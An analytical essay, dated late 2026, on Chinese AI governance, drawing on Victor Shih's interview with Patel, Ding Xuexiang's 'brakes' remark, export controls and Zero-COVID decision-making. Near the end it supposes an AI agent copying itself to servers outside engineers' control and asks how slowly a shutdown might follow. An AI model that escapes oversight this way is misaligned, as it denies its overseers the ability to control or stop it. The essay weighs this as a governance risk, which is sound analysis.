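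Ding kept his position through the purges of 2026. On October 13 he discussed AI development and governance with the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, which Tim Cook chairs (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026)). On October 21 he was still a vice premier and Standing Committee member when he met foreign scientists (Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier meets foreign representatives attending International Science Council meeting* (2026)).

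### What Ding meant by brakes

Shih's best evidence about Chinese leaders' aims is a remark Ding Xuexiang made at the World Economic Forum in Davos on January 21, 2025. Shih called it "extremely revealing" and summarised it as a refusal to go all out on AI without knowing what the brakes are. In the official account, the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), Ding compares AI to a car on an expressway and says the driver will not feel safe accelerating unless the brakes work.

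Shih's summary is fair, but the official text gives little support to his explanation. Ding was answering a question about how AI could benefit humanity. He named economic transition, modernisation and a better life for China's people as the country's aims, and he wanted the United Nations to lead on global rules, citing its experience with nuclear safety and biosecurity. He didn't mention anyone using AI against the party. He was unlikely to raise that at Davos, so the omission doesn't refute Shih, but Shih infers the political motive from how the party usually behaves.

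Diplomacy explains Ding's remark at least as well. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China’s AI positions at Davos* (2025) treats it as a restatement of existing policy that contrasted China with the United States. Ding also said that China would not engage in excessive international competition. Three months later, Xi urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, as Johnson (2025) reports in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. Xi's words to his colleagues are probably a better guide to Chinese aims than Ding's at Davos, and they support Shih's point about competition.

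Johnson goes further and argues that AGI has become a top priority for the party. He points to a state-backed AGI institute founded in Beijing in 2020, local AGI programmes, and the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which sets goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The local programmes use the term AGI, but much of his national-level evidence concerns general-purpose models and agents for use in factories, science and public services, and he calls Xi's endorsement of AGI tacit. His evidence shows a strong wish for powerful AI and wide adoption, but not a national plan to build a system that could replace most intellectual workers.

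Chinese regulators also worry about accidents. Sheehan writes that the CAC originally concentrated on political content, but that over the past two years or so it and its subordinate bodies have taken up AI-enabled cyberattacks, psychological harm and the risks of agents. In 2025 two of those bodies published a framework that gives significant space to extreme risks, including loss of human control. Officials who feared only subversion would have little reason to cover those risks. Political control is the older concern and probably the stronger one, but reliable ways to restrain AI systems would help with both.

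Patel's harder objection was that Beijing had responded to DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm. Large technology companies rushed to adopt its models, and Xi met the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Shih replied that the party would help DeepSeek but also make sure it could stop the company. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, since either enthusiasm or caution from Beijing would fit it.

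Beijing has let companies release AI systems that it cannot recall, which is a better test of how much the party values brakes. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, and Shih mentioned collaborators who keep a copy on a hard drive. If brakes were "just as important" to the party as the AI itself, as Shih told Patel, it should have been much more reluctant to allow this.

### Shih's predictions in December 2026

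Shih did not expect the party to create a separate leading group for AGI. He seems to be right so far, since Sheehan's mid-2026 map shows none. Shih also thought AI belonged with the cyberspace commission, but after ChatGPT appeared, the leadership apparently gave the job of coordinating it to the NDRC, without announcing the decision. Sheehan has heard that one of the NDRC's vice-chairs leads a working group across ministries, but could not confirm this. A party leading group could also exist without outsiders knowing, as the delay in revealing Ding's science post shows.

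Shih allowed an exception for a vast programme of data centres and power plants. It would need several leaders to share authority, which could justify a new group unless Xi gave Ding the power to run it all. Beijing is still working through existing bodies. In May 2026 Ding called for stronger central planning of a national computing network, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October the government opened a state company to develop data for AI, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026).

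Shih expected the party to designate people in every agency and company using AI who could stop it in an emergency. This has come only partly true. The five-year plan of March 2026 calls for monitoring and emergency response (The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026)). In April, the industry ministry and nine other agencies issued rules on ethics reviews, which build on a system of self-review by institutions (Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*). Financial regulators are drafting guidelines that would make a bank's risk committee approve high-risk uses, according to the privacy association IAPP. These measures mostly have people check a system before it goes into use, which falls well short of designating someone in every organisation who can halt a system that is already running.

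Shih was "all but certain" that someone at headquarters can shut DeepSeek down. He gave no direct evidence but inferred this from the teams he says every major Chinese internet company has. His example of a trigger was a flood of content related to Falun Gong, the banned spiritual movement, spreading faster than censors could handle. The inference is reasonable for DeepSeek's own website and app. Such a team could stop them from producing more of the content, but could not stop downloaded copies of the model.

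Patel suggested that companies could train models to avoid sensitive subjects, but Shih also predicted that the party would still want a person to check everything AI generates. Taken literally, Shih's prediction looks wrong. A chatbot answers each user privately and within seconds, so nobody could read every reply first. The CAC relies instead on registration, tests before release and labels on generated content. A weaker version of the prediction holds, because people still have to design the tests and judge the results, and censors can remove what users post, but Patel's suggestion was closer to what happened.

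Shih's prediction about funding has held up best, although it was also the safest. He expected AI to get resources because Xi wanted it, even though he put local government debt at 120 to 140 percent of GDP and said some teachers and civil servants went unpaid for four or five months of the year. China's total spending on research and development passed 3.92 trillion yuan in 2025, or 2.8 percent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China outlines sci-tech priorities for 2026-2030 to underpin high-quality development* (2026). That figure covers all fields, so it shows only that debt has not stopped Beijing from spending heavily on technology.

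Debt may hurt AI adoption more than research. The Jamestown Foundation's *‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* cites experts who warn that underfunded local governments could slow AI's spread through the economy. Generous funding doesn't guarantee good results either. Shih told Patel that state finance produces perhaps a dozen failures for every success, and he thought DeepSeek had started mainly with private investors' money.

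### How ministries and companies shape the rules

In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan described Chinese AI policymaking differently. He traced the country's early rules on recommendation algorithms and "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes. Mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies argued over the problems and worked out the technical details. Xi and other top leaders sometimes gave general guidance but were not the key players.

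This is strong evidence that Xi does not decide everything about AI, but weaker evidence about AGI, because rules on deepfakes carry much lower stakes than a decision to give one company most of the country's chips. Sheehan also found that the rules originated in the party's long-standing concerns about online content. Top leaders can set the aims and leave others to write the policy, in which case Sheehan and Shih would both be largely right.

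The draft export controls of October 16, 2026 show how the two accounts fit together. The commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to a catalogue. The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or key information infrastructure.

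By July, the commerce ministry had reportedly discussed export controls with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Analysts at Trivium China said that month that Beijing was weighing the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risks. The draft is compatible with a compromise between the two. According to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026), it protects what the state considers most sensitive but could still let DeepSeek and Alibaba expand abroad under closer supervision.

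Sheehan's account explains this process better, because two ministries wrote the proposal and companies seem to have influenced it. Shih's explains the priorities, because the draft protects state security while leaving companies room to compete. Ding may have had some influence, because the science ministry houses his commission's office, but neither his role nor Xi's is public. We also learn little from the draft about how China might slow or stop dangerous AI, because it limits what leaves the country and would not help anyone stop a dangerous model inside it.

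Stopping such a model could also be difficult because a leader, who could easily order a shutdown, might not be told that one was necessary. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that China has no clearly empowered body for evaluating the risks of the most advanced AI. Several agencies have relevant expertise or authority, but none has enough of both.

### What depends on weak subordinates

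Most of Shih's conclusions about AI require only a dominant leader. If Xi can purge anyone who resists him, he can direct money to AI whether or not his lieutenants have large followings, and they will keep quiet in meetings for fear of being purged. The Party would want a way to stop AI systems that threatened its rule even if it were run by a committee of equals.

Xi might put someone who is bad at the job in charge of AI, and weak subordinates would have less chance of blocking the appointment or correcting the appointee's mistakes than officials with followings of their own. Ding is a poor example of this danger because Shih rates him highly. He Lifeng is a better example if Shih is right about Tianjin, and he could become more important to AI through the talks with Washington.

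Chinese agencies still compete for authority over AI, though such turf fights should also fade under a coalition of the weak. When Beijing debated setting up an AI safety institute in 2024, Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy competed to control it. The result was an association of existing organisations, reportedly under the NDRC. In 2023, a new data agency under the NDRC took some powers from the CAC, and its first director came from the CAC, perhaps as a compromise. This competition supports Shih's view that Xi had not built a coalition of the weak in Mao's sense.

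That could change if AI became as powerful as Patel expects. Whoever controlled it might gain the means to challenge Xi, even if he started with few followers, much as Jiang Zemin grew stronger in office. Shih did not make this argument, but it follows from his book's logic. Xi would have reason to choose someone with a small network and to keep regulation, research and computing under different people. Cai, Ding and the NDRC already divide the work in roughly this way. But the US government also spreads responsibility for AI across many agencies, so the division alone is poor evidence that Xi is protecting himself.

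## What reaches the top leader, and why mistakes last

A leader who can stop a dangerous AI system with one order still has to learn that it is dangerous, and he has to want to stop it. This can go wrong in three ways. Officials may keep the problem from him. Interested groups may send him experts who disagree, so he has to guess who is right. Or he may hear good advice, believe it and reject it for political reasons. More honest reporting would not help in the third case, though people often describe all three as a dictator's lack of information.

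Shih thinks that Xi hears plenty of expert advice, and that bad policy comes mostly from politics and from the groups that choose the experts.

### What Xi hears

Shih told Patel that China's leaders talk to experts all the time. People who had lectured to the Politburo told him that Xi and his colleagues know the content of the main talk beforehand, but that the questions afterwards are unscripted. Xi then makes remarks, which become policy. Shih estimates that the leaders meet about policy on some 270 days a year.

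Unscripted questions help Xi judge whether a professor knows the subject, but they are less useful for finding out whether his policies are working, because the professor must decide how frank to be with a man who can end his career. Who arranged the invitation also matters because, according to Shih, interest groups close to the leadership know that Xi listens to experts and bring him experts of their own. When the advice conflicts, Xi has to make "some kind of gut call". Shih called this his intuition and said he was still trying to test it with data.

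Xi's instincts are probably better on some subjects than others. Shih thinks his political instincts are very good when it comes to controlling the party and the army. On economics, Xi seems to rely on an adviser's talking points. Shih also doubts that Xi understands the intricacies of technology, although Xi cares about it a great deal. Xi is therefore badly placed to settle a dispute between AI experts himself.

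The Wall Street Journal's *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* (2026) gives a darker picture in passages quoted by the news site Political Wire (2026). Government advisers and former officials say the purges have made key parts of the government reluctant to act. Officials sometimes withhold bad news from Xi and sometimes make up good news. Kurt Campbell, who dealt with senior Chinese officials as US deputy secretary of state, told the paper he saw in them "an intense desire to retire from the arena".

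The Journal's report is partly compatible with Shih's account. Shih spoke to Patel in May 2025, before the purge of Zhang Youxia and the other large purges of 2026, and the fear may have grown since. The two accounts also concern different people. A minister who reports on his own programme has a record to defend, unlike a professor who lectures on semiconductors. The Journal's sources are well placed to notice fear, but we can't tell from the phrase "in some cases" how common the deception is.

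Two stories from 2024 suggest that unwelcome facts reached Xi but the explanations for them may not have. Early that year he was frustrated that India's stock markets were doing better than China's, since he thought the larger economy should have the stronger market, according to a summary of the Journal's investigation in IANS's *Xi's purges hurt governance, diplomacy*. Patel mentioned that Xi also asked that year why China lacked new billion-dollar technology companies. People wondered whether anyone had told him that the 2021 crackdown on the industry was the reason. That explanation would have meant blaming his own government.

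There is better evidence of concealment at lower levels of government. In *Concealing Corruption* (2018), the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Kaiping Chen studied internal communications between a Chinese monitoring agency and the officials above it. The agency was supposed to pass on complaints that citizens had posted online. It systematically concealed complaints of corruption that implicated lower officials or people tied to them by patronage, mostly by leaving them out and rarely by outright falsification. The study covers local government, so we can't infer from it what reaches Xi. But it suggests that an official with many followers has many people to protect. Weak officials would have less reason to hide bad news to protect followers, though they might have more to fear from delivering it.

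The party has long known about the problem. In 2016 the website of its discipline commission published an essay titled "A Thousand Yes-Men Cannot Equal One Honest Advisor", which several China specialists discussed in ChinaFile's *Cracks in Xi Jinping's Fortress?* (2016).

### Zero-COVID and the vaccines

Zero-COVID, China's policy of stamping out every outbreak with mass testing, quarantines and lockdowns, followed a clear case of concealment. The China Project's *Beijing promotes vaccine nationalism and new COVID-19 conspiracies* (2021) attributes the failure of the first few weeks largely to information control, and calls the measures that came next harsh but effective. Xi therefore had good reason to trust the policy at first, but his decision to keep it through 2022 needs explaining.

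Some criticism of the zero-COVID policy was public, so ignorance is a poor explanation for why it lasted. In November 2021 Guan Yi, a leading virologist at the University of Hong Kong, warned of economic collapse if local officials kept trying to wipe out every trace of the virus, according to Bloomberg's *Top Chinese virologist slams China's 'COVID Zero' policy* (2021). But other experts gave Xi reasons to continue. Liang Wannian, who headed the health commission's expert panel on COVID, strongly supported the policy and then supported abandoning it. So did Zhong Nanshan, the country's best-known respiratory doctor, who ended 2022 with what a blogger quoted by China Media Project called "a serious crisis of credibility". Both men may have sincerely changed their minds as the virus became milder, but if they were following the leadership, they were not giving it independent advice.

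The choice of vaccines is the best example of leaders overriding advice. China relied on vaccines from two domestic companies, Sinopharm and Sinovac, and did not approve the newer mRNA vaccines for its own citizens. *China's Vaccine Diplomacy and Its Implications for Global Health Governance* gives these ranges for protection against symptomatic disease after two doses.

| Vaccine | Efficacy |
|---|---|
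| Sinovac | 36–62% |
| Sinopharm | 65–86% |
| Pfizer-BioNTech | 90–97% |
| Moderna | 90–97% |

The trials took place in different countries and at different times, so the figures are only roughly comparable, and protection against death is a separate matter. Still, the gap was large, and Chinese officials knew about it. In April 2021 the director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention reportedly said Chinese vaccines "don't have very high protection rates".

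Beijing also had an easy way to get a better vaccine, because the Chinese company Fosun Pharma was a partner of BioNTech. Fortune (2021) reported that in January 2021 China was preparing to roll out the BioNTech vaccine while state media repeatedly attacked it. Regulators still hadn't cleared it in May 2022, when health experts quoted by the Taipei Times (2022) blamed politics and national pride. That November, during a visit by the German chancellor, China agreed to let foreign residents have the BioNTech vaccine. After the border with Hong Kong reopened in January 2023, The Wire China (2023) found that mainland tourists were filling clinics there to get mRNA boosters. Two months later the government authorised an mRNA vaccine from the Chinese company CSPC for emergency use, according to TIME's *China Approves Its First mRNA COVID Vaccine* (2023).

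Shih explains this sequence by saying that leaders believed the experts but wanted to help the domestic pharmaceutical industry. Doubts about safety are an unlikely explanation, since a government that had them would hardly have offered the vaccine to foreigners first. Shih told Patel that the companies needed cash to pay for future research in advanced biology, one of the fields in China's industrial plans, and that the state wanted a national brand. He also said the companies were state-owned. Sinopharm is, but Sinovac is private, and so is Fosun, which would have profited from the BioNTech vaccine. Pride in a Chinese product therefore fits the decisions better than a wish to protect state firms.

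Shih said he had a paper showing that the leadership knew what the experts thought. He probably meant *Vaccine Nationalism* (2024), written with P. J. Chester and listed on his UC San Diego profile. It is about how state media misinformed different audiences about Western vaccines and promoted Chinese ones. Propaganda is weak evidence of what leaders privately believed. *Vaccines, media and politics*, a separate study of press coverage, found that China Daily favoured Chinese vaccines and the New York Times favoured Western ones. A newspaper can favour its own country's products even if no leader knows they are worse. The disease-control director's remark and the exception for foreigners support Shih's claim more directly.

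Even these do not show what Xi himself heard. When Patel asked whether the leaders knew that people were locked in their apartments and starving, Shih did not say, and returned to his point that the party puts its own power first. Xi could have been well informed about vaccines, because scientists briefed the leadership on them, but badly informed about the lockdowns, because local officials were reporting on their own failures.

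### Why the policy lasted, and how it ended

Shih argued in China Leadership Monitor that bad policies, such as zero-COVID, can last even if no one lies about the facts. The new members of the Standing Committee, he said, had risen by supporting Xi's policies whether or not they were good policies. They would keep supporting them and would accuse anyone who objected of "deviation", which might raise their own standing with Xi.

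A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an official thinks there is a probability $q$ that Xi is ready to change course. If Xi is ready, the official gains $B$ by having spoken up, and if not, the official loses $C$. Speaking up is worthwhile only if

$$qB > (1-q)C, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{C}{B+C}.$$

If the punishment is nine times as large as the reward, an official must be more than 90 percent sure that Xi is ready to end the policy before criticizing it makes sense. Purges increase the punishment, $C$. An official who accuses a critic of deviation benefits whenever Xi is not ready. Everyone may therefore privately want the policy to end while Xi hears only support for it. Once he signals a change, every official's confidence that he is ready, $q$, rises sharply, which would explain why official experts changed their message so abruptly in late 2022.

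This mechanism also requires only a dominant leader, not weak officials. Having their own followings might still help critics speak up, as it helped Mao's colleagues after the Great Leap Forward, but millions had died by then.

Chinese authorities abandoned Zero-COVID, Shih's example, in late 2022, almost as soon as his interview appeared in the journal's winter issue that year. Fahimi's history of China's pandemic response places the decision after the "A4 Revolution", protests in which people held up blank sheets of paper. The reversal is consistent with Shih's view, since he had called changing a bad policy incredibly difficult, not impossible, and a year had passed since Guan's warning. Xi may have learned from the protests what his officials would not tell him, though the timing alone does not prove that the protests changed his mind. The virus was also spreading faster than local governments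 could contain it.

The reversal was quick but badly prepared. In May 2022, one of the experts in the Taipei Times had argued that China did not have to choose between Zero-COVID and giving up completely, because it could approve the BioNTech vaccine and encourage boosters to protect the elderly. When China reopened about half a year later, Chinese citizens still could not get the BioNTech vaccine on the mainland.

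Patel called Zero-COVID reckless. Shih called it conservative, because Xi kept the lockdowns longer than necessary. He added that Xi had been in power for twelve years without risking an invasion of Taiwan. Putin's failure to take Ukraine quickly, after bad intelligence, had probably made Xi even more careful, since Xi could not be sure his own information was right. A leader who knows that people may be misleading him can allow for it by taking fewer risks.

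This kind of caution keeps existing policy in place, so it is safe only if that policy is safe. Xi kept Zero-COVID because it had worked in 2020. If rapid AI adoption seems to be working, the same temperament could lead him to continue it too.

### The same failures in AI policy

The evidence about what Xi hears comes from other fields, so applying it to AI is inference. The nearest precedent for a laboratory or ministry overstating its progress is in computer chips. Shih told Patel that when a chip company applies for a loan, the state bank can't judge the technology, so it sends the application to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. An official there and a panel of experts, who are supposed to have no stake in the company, approve or reject the application. If they approve it, the bank lends and has little reason to check further, because the money isn't its own.

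The panel existed because the banks knew they needed independent advice, but some of the reviewers took part in the fraud. According to Shih, companies submitted bogus projects, got them approved and took part of the money, and the authorities eventually jailed dozens of people in the ministry. He named no companies or officials, so the scale is hard to check. The scheme still illustrates how interested parties can capture the experts who are meant to inform a decision.

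An AI company would find it harder to fake a released model than a chip company would to fake a factory plan. Anyone can test a downloadable model, and foreign researchers would soon notice if it performed badly. Companies can more easily exaggerate the quality of systems still in the laboratory, or of chips promised but not yet delivered. Safety measures are probably the easiest to exaggerate, because few outsiders can tell whether a company ran its tests properly. Beijing could therefore know accurately what its models can do but greatly overestimate how well companies control them.

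If a safety warning conflicted with industrial goals, the decision would look more like the one on vaccines. Xi might accept that a model was dangerous and still let the company release it, to keep up with the United States or to support a national champion. Much would depend on the kind of danger. In Shih's ranking, the party's power comes above growth and public health, so a warning that a model could help people organise against the party should get a quick response, while a warning about accidents that would mainly hurt the public might not. Experts who understood this would have reason to present every risk as political. That could get them a hearing, but it would make it harder for Xi to tell the risks apart.

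The companies and ministries that wanted the release could also bring their own experts, who could support it honestly because AI researchers disagree about many risks. Xi would again have to decide by instinct. Officials who had built their careers on his push for AI could then make accusations of deviation against the people who had raised the alarm.

If engineers discovered that an AI agent had copied itself to servers outside their control, the news might have to pass from the company to a local regulator, then to an agency in Beijing, then to Cai Qi or Ding Xuexiang, and finally to Xi. Each person could wait for more evidence before delivering bad news. If officials will not act without explicit instructions, as the Journal reports, the response could be too slow even if everyone reported honestly.

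Fear does not always cause delay, though. Shih gave Patel the example of a billionaire who tries to move a fortune abroad with a fake invoice. The foreign-exchange official refuses to approve the payment, because someone in Beijing would notice and the official would be in jail within a week. A censor who stops a chatbot from producing banned political content is similarly unlikely to be punished for being too strict. But an engineer who shuts down a leading company's best model because of odd behaviour could be punished for it, especially if the behaviour turned out to be harmless. Beijing could make stopping the safer choice by announcing in advance that it will not punish anyone for halting a system in good faith.

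AI might also change what the leader hears. A government could use it to read millions of complaints, or to compare official statistics with satellite images and electricity use, without relying on the officials responsible. But Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that machine learning needs accurate feedback to correct its errors. Where people censor themselves and officials falsify figures, the training data are distorted too, and a leader who trusts the results may become more confident in his mistakes.

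Their argument is strongest for public opinion, which people can easily hide, and weaker for things that sensors can measure. In a small example of this difference from his own research, Shih found DeepSeek the most useful model for tracking Chinese policy, because it turned up official documents and high-level statements where another Chinese model returned social media. A model like that is useful for learning what the government wants, but an official who asked it whether a policy was working might get back the government's own account.

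### How quickly one leader could stop

One-man rule may also have an advantage. If Xi became convinced that AI development had to stop, he would not need to win a vote or fight the companies in court. His government could probably close data centres, since it has been willing to halt profitable activities before. It cracked down on technology companies in 2021, and Shih says it "basically killed the land market in 2022", although local governments had relied on land sales for revenue.

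These cases are good evidence that Beijing can stop an industry quickly, but little evidence of whether it would choose the right moment. Xi's question about the missing technology companies suggests that he may not have understood how much damage the crackdown had done. A halt also might not last. Xi could lift it as easily as he had imposed it, and officials who wanted to keep it would then face the same accusation of deviation as critics of any other policy.

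It therefore matters a great deal what it would take to convince Xi. By the end of Zero-COVID, the policy's harm was visible in the streets and in the economy, and he could learn about it without trusting anyone's report. But the early signs of a dangerous AI system might be a few odd test results that only the developer had seen.
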